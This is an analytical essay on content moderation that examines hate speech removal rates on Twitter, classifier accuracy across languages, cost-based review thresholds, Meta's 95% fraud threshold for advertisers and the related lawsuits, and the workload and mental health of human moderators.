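Prevention is this cheap only because few hateful tweets reach many people. Two thirds of them had no engagement in their first ten minutes, and the 11% with the most engagement drew 80% of the total. Having reviewers check 80% of all hateful tweets, including those nobody saw, would cost 16.6% of revenue.

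A maximum fine is useful for judging scale, but whether hiring reviewers would save the company money also depends on how likely the fine is. In 2022, NetzDG already required platforms to remove illegal hate speech, yet hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in other languages. The researchers suggest that this may be because regulators had used the law to punish reporting and procedural failures rather than failures to remove hate speech.

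### Is money really the limit?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that persistent hate "reflects resource allocation, not technical limits". This holds today only if platforms still behave roughly as Twitter did in 2022, models are still good enough to rank posts, and reviewers judge correctly and in time. The contrast with scams supports the conclusion only if Twitter could have enforced its hate policy as easily as its rules against scams.

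The audit covers one day on one platform, Twitter, which changed owners during the five months before the second check. The researchers attribute most of the result to the old management, because its moderators stayed for about a month after the change and most enforcement probably happens within weeks. Removal rates were also low in earlier years and on Facebook. The researchers cite an estimate that Twitter removed 3.6% of English hate speech within a month in 2020, and leaked documents that put Facebook's figure at about 5% in 2021.

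More recent evidence is less precise. Ofcom (2026) reviewed material from groups that monitor antisemitism, anti-Muslim hatred and terrorism, and concluded that illegal hate and terror content persists on some of the largest platforms. According to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026), X promised in May 2026 to review suspected illegal hate and terror posts within 24 hours on average, and 85% of them within 48 hours of a user's report.

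X sent Ofcom its first quarterly report in October. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reports that reviews had become faster but that Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X takes down illegal content. This is some evidence against the idea that review capacity is the whole problem, but it isn't decisive, because hurried reviews could also result from having too few reviewers, and X and Ofcom may disagree about what is illegal.

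GPT-5.1 classified each tweet without the conversation or the author's history, which made the test hard. Its instructions also defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, which seems broader than the direct attacks the annotators were looking for. Some of its false alarms may come from that wording. Newer models have since superseded GPT-5.1.

Testing a model with only a bare prompt can underestimate what it can do. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) compares ways of applying the law on hate speech to 868 texts. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had a recall of at least 0.91 but a precision below 0.40. When the same model worked through an explicit map of the legal rules, its precision rose to 0.83 and its recall fell to 0.84, so it could decide reasonably well on that dataset.

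Twitter is a much harder setting because hate is much rarer there. The scores in the Rulemapping paper imply that about 9% of its texts were hateful and that the better method wrongly flagged a little under 2% of the rest. If the method kept the same recall and false alarm rate on tweets, of which 0.29% are hateful, its precision would drop to about 12%. To reach 80% precision, it would have to flag no more than about six in every 10,000 tweets that aren't hateful. That may be possible, because most tweets are about everyday subjects and are much easier to rule out than the texts in a legal dataset, but only a test on a representative sample of tweets could show whether it is.

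If models do learn to decide, there is less reason to follow the researchers' practical advice to keep people in charge of decisions, though their claim that technology isn't the obstacle becomes stronger.

The simulation assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see, but the study's own labelling gives reason to doubt this. Three annotators voted on the tweets, and a researcher rechecked every tweet that at least one of them had called hateful. Of 423 hateful tweets, all three annotators had identified 103, two had identified 151, and only one had identified the remaining 169. Three reviewers who voted as the annotators did and decided by majority would miss 40% of the hateful tweets they saw. Real reviewers might do better, since they would be reading a list of suspect tweets rather than thousands of mostly harmless ones.

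The simulation also assumes that reviewers act promptly. It uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure how much exposure review would prevent. Reviewers can't undo likes that have already happened, so this measure is a stand-in for later engagement. If reviewers recognise 60% of the hateful exposure they examine, and 60% of a tweet's exposure is still to come when they act, the 80% in the table falls to about 29%. Preventing a given amount of exposure would therefore take more reviewing than the table suggests, and better classifiers alone wouldn't eliminate these losses.

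Twitter may have caught scammers by how their accounts behaved, without interpreting what they wrote, so its record on scams doesn't prove that it could enforce any rule it wanted to. Of the 83 scam tweets that disappeared, 78 did so because Twitter suspended the account. Among users who had posted scams or adult content, the typical suspended account was about nine months old and had 22 followers. Among users who had posted hate and kept their accounts, the typical account was over two years old and had 275 followers.

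The researchers anticipated this objection and adjusted for account age, followers and posting rate, which reduced the effect of scams on removal only from 38 points to 27.5. But they could adjust only for public data, and a platform also has private data on its users. The comparison shows that Twitter directed effective enforcement at scams rather than hate, but it can't show that the same effort would have worked equally well on hate.

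### Languages

The choice between resources and technology differs by language. The table below lists the best classifier's average precision and the simulated effect of the reported staff for each language. A random ordering would have an average precision about equal to the share of tweets that are hateful, which is 0.0025 for Arabic and German.

| Language | Share of tweets that are hateful | Average precision | Exposure prevented by reported staff |
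|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 0.31 | Meaningful |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.28 | Near zero |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.21 | Near zero |
| German | 0.25% | 0.12 | Meaningful |
| English | 0.19% | 0.11 | Meaningful |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.08 | Near zero |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.08 | No staffing figure |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.02 | No staffing figure |

The classifier ranks Spanish tweets far better than German ones, but the reported staff would prevent almost no exposure in Spanish, because there are nearly ten times as many Spanish tweets and too few reviewers to read the highest-ranked ones. There is a strong case that the problem in Spanish and Portuguese is a shortage of reviewers.

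Arabic would need at least ten times as many reviewers as German for a comparable result, partly because the classifier ranks Arabic tweets poorly. The ranking barely works in Turkish. *HateDay* estimated that reviewing the top-ranked 10% of tweets would catch 70–90% of the hate in most languages but only 40% in Turkish, which Perspective API didn't officially support. Turkish and Arabic also raise the total cost of covering all eight languages, so a better classifier for those two would achieve some of what a larger budget would.

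More training data may not be enough to close these gaps. Across its 12 languages and countries, *HateDay* found no significant link between the amount of labelled data and performance on real tweets. However, performance correlated (0.76) with how closely the targets of hate in research datasets matched those on Twitter. English has the most data, but much of the hate in English tweets was political, and the datasets contain little political hate.

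The definition of hate matters as much as the language. A classifier trained on the definition in *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, scored 31% in *HateDay*, while Perspective API scored 9%. *HateDay* had partly borrowed that definition for its labels. When hate was defined by Twitter's narrower policy, Tonneau and colleagues found that Perspective API did best on Nigerian tweets, but it scored only 0.05. Both results are based on small numbers of hateful tweets.

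Newer models still have this problem, and they err in different directions. *Explain the Flag* (2026) found that language models flag too much Greek text as hateful, which would mean more over-removal for Greek speakers. In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, Google's Gemini-3 missed far more of the hate in Chinese-language content, which would mean more under-removal for Chinese speakers. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes a model tuned only on English examples. In other languages, it recognised harmless text almost perfectly but handled slurs badly, since each language has its own.

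Moderation serves people who mix languages in one sentence even less well. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text. Classifiers built for a local mix of languages can help. *LionGuard 2* (2025) reports that its predecessor, a small classifier built for Singapore's mix, outperformed systems that use large language models.

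All these comparisons cover languages that researchers have studied. Tonneau and colleagues included only languages with at least one public hate speech dataset. Those eight languages account for 54% of the day's original tweets, and they don't include Japanese, which accounts for another 21%.

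## Who sets the thresholds and what they trade

The best thresholds for a platform depend on how bad each kind of mistake is, and a classifier's scores contain no information about that.

### Three costs and two thresholds

Suppose a post's score, *s*, is the true probability that the post violates a rule. Let *C*ₘ be the cost of a miss (approving a violating post), *C*ᵥ the cost of a wrongful removal, and *C*ᵣ the cost of a review. If reviewers are always right, the expected costs of the three options are

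$$\text{approve: } s\,C_m \qquad \text{remove: } (1-s)\,C_v \qquad \text{review: } C_r$$

Review costs less than approval when *s* is above *C*ᵣ/*C*ₘ, and less than removal when *s* is below 1 − *C*ᵣ/*C*ᵥ. The platform should therefore send a post to a reviewer when

$$\frac{C_r}{C_m} < s < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_v}$$

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a rule of this kind, with costs of 100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. The costs are illustrative and the model predicts days when a river is too warm for salmon, but the same arithmetic applies to posts. The thresholds are 1/100, or 0.01, and 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667.

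| Score | Cost of approving | Cost of removing | Cost of reviewing | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 2.99 | 1 | Approve |
| 0.30 | 30 | 2.1 | 1 | Review |
| 0.90 | 90 | 0.3 | 1 | Remove |

The lower threshold depends on how bad a miss is, and the upper one on how bad a wrongful removal is. If the platform decides that a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as it had assumed, the upper threshold rises from 0.667 to 0.967 and the lower one stays at 0.01. Zuckerberg promised this kind of change when he said Meta would require much higher confidence before taking posts down.

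Without reviewers, there is only one threshold, *C*ᵥ/(*C*ₘ + *C*ᵥ). With the same costs, it is 3/103, or about 0.03, so the platform would delete even posts that were 97% likely to be harmless. Few people would accept that for ordinary posts, which suggests that a ratio of 100 to 3 suits only the most dangerous content.

### When reviewers err or fall behind

A reviewer who is right with probability *a* adds the cost of their own mistakes. If they err equally often on violating and innocent posts, a review costs

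$$C_r + (1-a)\left[s\,C_m + (1-s)\,C_v\right]$$

With the same three costs, the band of scores that should go to review shrinks quickly.

| Reviewer accuracy | Scores that should go to review |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010 to 0.667 |
| 99% | 0.010 to 0.496 |
| 95% | 0.012 to 0.236 |
| 90% | 0.014 to 0.134 |
| Below about 67% | None |

The upper end falls so far because reviewers with 90% accuracy approve a tenth of violating posts, at a loss of 100 each, while automatic removal approves none. If a wrongful removal also carried a loss of 100, these reviewers would still be worth using for scores between 0.11 and 0.89. Mediocre reviewers are therefore most useful where wrongful approvals and wrongful removals are both serious.

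Yu and colleagues show that when the aim is simply to make fewer mistakes, reviewers help only if they are more accurate than the model on the posts they receive. Those tend to be the hardest posts for the model, so a reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can still help.

When reviewers can't cover the whole band, the platform should send them the posts where a review saves the most compared with the lower-cost automatic option. At our costs, the saving is greatest at a score of about 0.03, where approving and removing cost the same. If reviewers only have time for posts where a review saves at least one unit, the band narrows to scores between 0.02 and 0.333. The platform approves the posts it drops from the lower end and removes those it drops from the upper end, so a reviewer shortage increases both under-removal and over-removal.

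*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) considers a platform that treats wrongly removing a post and wrongly leaving one up as equally bad. Human review is then most valuable for posts with classifier scores closest to 0.5. Whether or not the platform weighs the two mistakes equally, extra reviewers bring diminishing returns, because the existing reviewers already receive the posts where review is most valuable.

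Delay also narrows the band if posts stay visible while they wait. Suppose 40% of a post's exposure happens before the reviewer acts, as in the earlier four-factor example. Even a perfect reviewer then prevents only 60% of the harm from a violating post, and review is the best option only for scores between about 0.017 and 0.047. A platform can avoid this by hiding posts until someone has reviewed them, but then innocent users have to wait.

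### Calibration

All of this assumes that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.8, for example, corresponds to an 80% chance of a violation. To check this, a platform can group posts by score, have people label a sample from each group, and compare the share of violations with the score. The check is hard near the lower threshold, since a thousand posts with a true risk of 1% contain only about ten violations.

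A classifier can rank posts perfectly and still be badly calibrated. It can also lose its calibration when violations become rarer. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set where 10% of posts violate the rules, then used on a platform where 0.3% do. If violating and innocent posts each look the same as they did in the test set, a post that scores 0.667 on the platform has about a 5% chance of being a violation. If the platform kept its upper threshold at 0.667, about 95% of the posts it removed near that score would be innocent.

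Better ranking of likely errors doesn't guarantee better decisions. Yu and colleagues trained an extra model to predict when their river classifier would be wrong. It ranked the classifier's errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but decisions that used it led to losses of 0.567 units a day, compared with 0.416 for a simple rule based on confidence alone. The extra model had to estimate risks close to 0.01 from only 1,195 examples, and it sent 44% of days to review, while the simple rule sent 31%.

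### The same thresholds on mixed-language text

In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) tested what happens when a platform chooses its thresholds on one kind of text and uses them on another. They trained a multilingual classifier to detect hate in English. Using 738 English examples, they then chose the thresholds that sent the fewest posts to review while approving at most 5% of hateful posts and automatically flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. The lower threshold was 0.031 and the upper was 0.80.

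They then used software to rewrite 3,017 other English examples in a mixture of Tamil and English, and in Tamil alone, while trying to preserve the meaning. The thresholds stayed the same.

| | English | Tamil and English mixed | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts approved | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| All posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
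| Decisions that differ from the English version | | 26.5% | 55.7% |

More than a quarter of the decisions changed when the text was mixed. For example, the classifier approved an English statement that Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group, which is harmless, but flagged the mixed version. It approved less hate in mixed text, but it also flagged more harmless posts and sent more than twice as many posts to reviewers. Approving less hate may not make a platform safer if it has a fixed number of reviewers, because the hate might stay visible while it waits in a longer queue.

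The size of the effect depends heavily on the classifier. With another model, the share of harmless posts flagged rose from 2.9% to 43.6%. The mixed text was artificial, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of it because the rewriting had gone wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often harmless posts by real Tamil speakers are flagged. They do show that the same pair of thresholds can be stricter for some users than for others, without anyone having decided that it should be.

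The researchers also tried sending a post to review whenever its English and mixed versions got different decisions. This reduced the share of hateful posts approved to 0.3% and the share of harmless posts flagged to 4.6%, but reviewers had to read 35.5% of all posts. A platform would also need a reliable way to produce the second version of each post.

### Meta's threshold for banning advertisers

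The most detailed public evidence on how a company chooses a threshold comes from internal Meta documents about advertising. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported on them in November and December 2025, and The Pulitzer Prizes has republished the articles. Advertisements differ from ordinary posts because the platform earns money from each advertisement it shows.

According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is committing fraud. Meta uses "penalty bids" to make likely scammers below that threshold pay more to win ad auctions. They should then win less often, but Meta earns more from each ad they do place.

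Meta estimated in December 2024 that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. It earned about $7 billion a year from these ads, according to another document. A broader estimate, which also covered ads for banned goods and illegal gambling, came to about $16 billion, or 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for financial fraud, while some large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes and keep advertising. In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million. The limit counted lost revenue from scams as well as from honest ads blocked by mistake.

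These facts support an argument that safety resided in the threshold:

1. Meta's software had already flagged many of the fraudulent advertisers.
2. They could keep advertising because their scores were below 95%, and a lower threshold would have stopped them.
3. A lower threshold would have done tolerable harm to honest advertisers, compared with the fraud it prevented.
4. Therefore the threshold, rather than the classifier, was what mostly determined how much fraud reached users.

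### Had the software flagged the scammers?

Reuters found that much of the fraud came from advertisers whom Meta's internal warning systems had flagged as suspicious, but its articles give neither the exact share nor the distribution of the advertisers' scores. Lowering the threshold modestly would have caught most of the flagged scammers if they scored between 80% and 95%, but if most scored around 20%, Meta would have needed a better classifier or a great many reviewers.

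Some scams were also outside the written rules. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that 77% broke no rule, although they "violate the spirit of the policy". These included fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology companies. A classifier that predicts rule violations can be perfectly accurate and still give such scams a low score. Because the police chose the examples, the 77% figure isn't an estimate for scams in general. Meta's advertiser scores may also have captured fraud that its content rules missed.

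The threshold for advertisers had no effect on scams that nobody paid to promote, such as fake dating profiles and hoax listings. Meta estimated that its users encountered 22 billion of these scam attempts a day, more than the number of high-risk scam ads. In 2023, staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports.

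So the claim that Meta had flagged the scammers is credible for a large part of paid fraud, but the share is unknown.

### Would a lower threshold have stopped them?

Meta's experience in China comes closest to an experiment. In 2024, Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and let new Chinese ad agencies back in, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

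The fall and the rebound together are good evidence that stricter enforcement reduces fraud. But the team used several tools at once, so this evidence doesn't show what a lower threshold would have done by itself.

For some accounts, the threshold may hardly have mattered. When software flagged an ad from one of Meta's main Chinese agencies, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach huge audiences. Horwitz tested the system by buying ads promising a 10% weekly return. In an early test without an agency, Meta's software shut his ad down immediately. Ads he placed through agency accounts ran for days and reached more than 20,000 people, although it isn't clear whether the software flagged them. An exemption like this, or a limit of 500 strikes, can make any threshold ineffective.

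A banned advertiser can also come back. To run ads, most advertisers needed only a user account with a name and a birthdate, which Meta often didn't verify. In May 2025, staff considered closing some Chinese accounts that were overwhelmingly running banned ads, and predicted that the advertisers would move to other accounts and "the revenue will return".

Identity checks make it harder for banned advertisers to return. In Meta's own tests, the checks immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%, but Meta's software then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries. The benefit of a lower threshold therefore depends on whether Meta applies it worldwide and verifies advertisers' identities.

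Finally, Meta was already charging higher prices to the suspected scam advertisers it didn't ban. Stone said that tests of these penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If that is right, a ban would have prevented only the harm that remained despite the higher prices.

### What would honest advertisers have lost?

If Meta's scores were calibrated, at least 95% of the advertisers it banned were fraudsters. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% would have banned more advertisers, of whom between 5% and 20% were honest. Meta accepts a similar error rate elsewhere, since its own figures imply that roughly 9% of its enforcement actions on Facebook are mistakes. But losing an advertising account can ruin a small business, which is much worse than losing one post.

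Under the cost rule, if the only choices are to ban an advertiser or do nothing, a 95% threshold makes sense when a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster active. That ratio is hard to defend if a fraudster can take thousands of dollars from each victim. The penalty bids make the threshold somewhat easier to defend. If higher prices halve the harm from fraudsters and cost an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban would, the ratio that justifies a 95% threshold falls to about 11 to 1.

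Besides banning advertisers it suspected of fraud or charging them more, Meta could have suspended them until they proved who they were. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. If a suspect has a 50% chance of being a fraudster and the check always works, spending $20 is worthwhile when a fraudster would otherwise cost victims more than $40. Real checks are less reliable because scammers can use AI to forge documents, and they also take up honest advertisers' time. Even so, this option weakens the case for leaving a likely fraudster active to protect honest businesses.

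Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. His criticism implies less total harm. It could also mean that Meta's methods for spotting fraud catch many honest advertisers, in which case a lower threshold would wrongly ban more of them. That depends on whether the estimate used the same signals as the bans, which the articles don't specify. Reuters quotes him criticizing only the 10.1% figure this way, not the separate estimate of 15 billion high-risk ads a day.

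He also said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager in charge of the effort had written to staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk. If the limit did apply, the team could have eliminated only about 4% of that revenue before reaching the $135 million limit, even if it never blocked an honest ad. If the true revenue was a quarter of the estimate, the share would be about 15%. The limit could therefore have kept most of the fraud running, whatever threshold the team preferred.

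For the paid scams that Meta had flagged, the harm depended mostly on Meta's rules for acting on the scores. Those rules included the 95% threshold, the strike limits, the exemptions for agencies and the cap on lost revenue, so a conclusion about the threshold alone is too narrow. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much the threshold contributed without knowing how many ads came from advertisers in each score range.

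### Whose costs count

The routing rule assigns no cost to removing a violating post. But a company that sells advertising loses revenue when it removes a scam ad. If that revenue is greater than the expected cost of fines and lost trust from running the ad, then on purely financial grounds the company should keep running it, even if it is certain the ad is fraudulent.

Meta compared costs this way in its documents. It anticipated fines of up to $1 billion and wrote in one document that revenue from the legally riskier scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy. Meta does ban advertisers and planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025, so fines can't have been its only consideration.

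Taiwan's regulators required Meta to verify all advertisers and threatened to fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta complied after its staff worked out that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment scam ads fell by 96%. The fines don't explain the whole drop, because Meta found a much smaller effect from verification in its tests, and Taiwan also began to scan ads with its own AI system.

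### The lawsuits

American courts have not yet imposed comparable costs on platforms for the scams they miss. Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post, and much of the litigation is about whether it covers scam ads.

In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a case from investors who lost money in a stock scam. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026) reports that the investors had plausibly alleged that the scammers used Meta's generative AI tools. American Banker explains that a platform loses its protection if it materially contributes to unlawful content. *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that another suit over investment scams failed at about the same time, at least for now, because the plaintiffs hadn't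 alleged that Meta helped create the ads.

Meta has since won several cases on other grounds. In June, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over AI-assisted investment scams because federal securities law barred the investors' state-law claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). Two more suits, over losses of nearly $30 million, failed for the same reason in July, although Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* indicates that this may not be final. None of these rulings depended on how certain Meta should be before it bans an advertiser.

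In April, the Consumer Federation of America filed a class action in Washington accusing Meta of identifying high-risk advertisers and charging them more instead of removing them, according to Tech Justice Law's *Consumer Federation of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Winters, who works for the federation, writes that Meta has asked the court to dismiss the case, relying partly on its terms of service and partly on Section 230. The federation was still contesting that request in July, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

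Public authorities are also suing Meta. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, and Santa Clara County in California sued in May 2026. The county alleges that Meta deliberately kept scams that were profitable enough, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘A battle worth fighting’* (2026). On October 22, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties, restitution and an order requiring Meta to address the ads.

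Meta calls the Rhode Island case "unfounded" and says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year. That number isn't enough to judge whether Meta's threshold was too high, because it doesn't include ads that Meta suspected were scams but left running.

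## What human reviewers contribute, and under what conditions

Whether a post is worth sending to a reviewer depends on how often reviewers are right. But deciding cases is only one of the functions reviewers serve in a pipeline, and their working conditions suit some of these functions better than others.

### Four functions

Platforms differ widely in how many decisions they leave to people. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites figures from X showing that software alone handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech in 2024. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and attributes over 97% of those removals to automated detection, as Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*.

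Besides deciding cases, reviewers can notice harm that no rule or classifier covers yet. Meta's staff did something similar when they found that most of the scams Singapore's police had referred to them broke no written rule. This helps only if the person who notices the harm can tell someone who can change the rules or the software.

Reviewers also produce the labels that train and check models. RMIT University's newsletter *The Repost* (2026) describes how models learn from moderators' decisions to filter harmful content. Meta also checks its precision against human judgment. The same kind of mistake can therefore do damage at several stages. If reviewers regularly miss threats written in a certain slang, a classifier trained on their labels will give such threats low scores, fewer of them will reach the queue, and auditors who don't know the slang won't notice.

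Finally, a person can answer for a decision by explaining it, reconsidering it and taking responsibility if it was wrong. RMIT notes that companies may need a human in the loop for legal and reputational reasons as well as for accuracy.

### A working day

Moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes make thousands of decisions in a shift (Spence and DeMarco, 2025, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*). An eight-hour shift without breaks would allow 960 decisions at 30 seconds each, or 2,880 at 10 seconds.

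Court records from Kenya describe a slightly slower pace. Meta used a contractor called Sama to review Facebook content in Nairobi, and former moderators are suing both companies. In *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, Odongo (2026) reports that workers initially had 70 seconds, and later 50, to read each item, find any violations, make a decision and apply labels. One moderator described becoming "just a machine doing tasks every 50 seconds". Sama didn't respond to the newspaper's questions.

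Fifty seconds is plenty for an obvious case of nudity but very little for a long video, which reviewers must watch to the end to identify exactly where it breaks a rule, according to a former Facebook moderator quoted by RMIT. If the target is an average, a three-minute video takes the time allotted to nearly four items, so the reviewer has to hurry through others. Looking up an unfamiliar phrase or reading an earlier argument between two users also leaves less time for other items.

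A shift like this leaves time for routine decisions and the labels they produce. It leaves much less time for noticing new harms, because a reviewer who stops to describe a new scam falls behind. Sama's moderators also signed agreements that barred them from discussing their work outside the company. These agreements wouldn't prevent them from reporting a new scam internally, but they make it harder for researchers and journalists to learn what reviewers are seeing.

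Employers also measure accuracy, and the result depends on how they sample decisions. Suppose a contractor sets a target of 95% and an auditor rechecks 50 of each reviewer's decisions every week. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time would miss the target in about 46% of weeks by chance alone, and one who is right 90% of the time would meet it in about 11% of weeks.

A larger sample would reduce the noise, but the accuracy score could still reward the wrong behaviour. If nine tenths of the posts in the queue follow the rules, a reviewer who approves everything is 90% accurate and catches no violations. An auditor can avoid this by measuring accuracy separately for posts that break the rules and posts that don't. Even then, the score measures agreement with the auditor's reading of the rules, so a reviewer who removes a harmful post that the rules allow gets a lower score.

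Most of this work happens far from the platforms' headquarters. In one study, 97% of the moderators at TaskUs, an American outsourcing company, worked in Southeast Asia or India. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, describe this as typical of the industry. According to court documents in the Kenyan case, moderators earned about $2.20 an hour in Kenya, compared with $18 to $20 in some other countries.

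Reviewers can only judge posts in languages they know, wherever they are based and however fast they work. In the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, the moderators X reported for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic were too few to prevent much of users' exposure to hate.

### Moderators' mental health

Estimates of how many moderators are unwell vary widely. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), Gauthier, Ali and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators they recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and compared 19 moderators in the United States with 26 data labellers and technical support workers. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 moderators at a company that employs about 200. Savio and colleagues, who work for TaskUs, followed 311 of its moderators.

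*Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of the 185 people in the lawsuit. The moderators' lawyers filed the results in court in December 2024.

| Moderators | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 166 in four countries (Gauthier and colleagues) | Questionnaire for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the PDS-5 | 25.9% above the clinical cutoff |
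| The same 166 | Depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9 | 48.5% above the cutoff |
| 19 in the US (Gauthier and colleagues) | PDS-5 | 26.3% above the cutoff |
| The same 19 | Clinical interview for current PTSD | One person (5.3%) |
| 160 at one company (Spence and DeMarco) | General distress questionnaire, the CORE-10 | 24.4% moderate to severe |
| 311 at TaskUs (Savio and colleagues) | Secondary traumatic stress, on a scale from 10 to 50 | Average of 21.1 at the start and 21.2 after about a year, when 131 remained |
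| 144 claimants in Kenya (Stockwell) | Assessment by Kanyanya | 81% with severe PTSD |

The American sample shows that the questionnaire rates are not rates of diagnosed illness. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD cutoff, but trained interviewers diagnosed only one. About 15% of the comparison group also scored above the cutoff, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

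In the interviews, moderators did have clearly more severe PTSD symptoms than the comparison group, though mostly below the level of a diagnosis. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 people in the comparison group. Eleven moderators had suffered major depression in the past, compared with seven people in the other group, but some may have had it before they became moderators. Gauthier and colleagues didn't assess anyone before they started the job, so they can't show that the work caused these differences.

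The Kenyan rate can't be generalized to all moderators either. The people assessed were suing for compensation and had volunteered for the assessment, and those with the worst symptoms may have been the most likely to sue. But self-selection among the claimants can't fully explain the high rate, because even if none of the 41 who weren't assessed had severe PTSD, the rate among all 185 would be about 63%.

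Kanyanya concluded that the main cause was their work, which exposed them daily to videos of murder, suicide and sexual abuse. Odongo reports that symptoms persisted for at least a year after they left. Meta declined to comment on the medical reports because of the lawsuit. It said that its contracts set out expectations about counselling, training and pay, and that moderators can blur graphic content or view it in black and white.

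Part of the difference between the moderators in Kenya and those in the surveys may come from how much disturbing material they saw. In Spence and DeMarco's sample, just over a quarter of moderators saw distressing content every day. These moderators scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link with hours of exposure, but most of their participants spent around four hours a day or less on such content, so the study couldn't test the effects of longer exposure.

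The TaskUs results are the best evidence that the work need not steadily worsen moderators' mental health. The company screened applicants, offered moderators resilience training during paid hours, and found no significant rise in secondary traumatic stress. Burnout and resilience worsened slightly. However, the study had no comparison group, and 180 of the 311 moderators have no final score. The researchers couldn't tell whether these people had left the company, joined too late for a third survey, or chosen not to respond.

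Judging from the published averages, these 180 people averaged about 22.3 at the middle survey, while the 131 with a final score averaged 20.4. If the more stressed moderators were more likely to leave, the final average is too optimistic. Moderation can also be better than other jobs. Half of the 89 moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

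### Do strain and speed cause mistakes?

None of these health studies measured how accurately moderators decided cases. Odongo reports that time targets push moderators to rush and increase the risk of error, but gives no error rates. The link between distress or quotas and worse decisions is therefore only inferred from this evidence.

Psychological harm to reviewers could plausibly lead to more missed violations. Avoidance is a symptom of PTSD, and a reviewer who looks away from a violent video may miss the detail that determines which rule it breaks. High turnover could also deprive a team of people who know local slang and recurring offenders. However, a distressed reviewer might instead become more cautious and remove too much, without missing more violations.

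Faster review can catch more violations in total, even if reviewers recognise a smaller share of the ones they see. Cutting the time per item from 70 seconds to 50 raises the number of items reviewed in an eight-hour shift from about 411 to 576. If a reviewer recognises 90% of violations at the slower pace, they would catch more at the faster pace as long as they still recognised more than about 64%, assuming the extra posts were just as likely to violate the rules.

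A manager who counts only the violations caught could favour a quota that makes reviewers considerably less accurate, because faster reviewers see more posts and may catch more violations overall. Seeing more posts also gives them more chances to remove innocent ones. If cutting review time from 70 to 50 seconds per post raises the share of innocent posts wrongly removed from 5% to 10%, wrongful removals per shift nearly triple.

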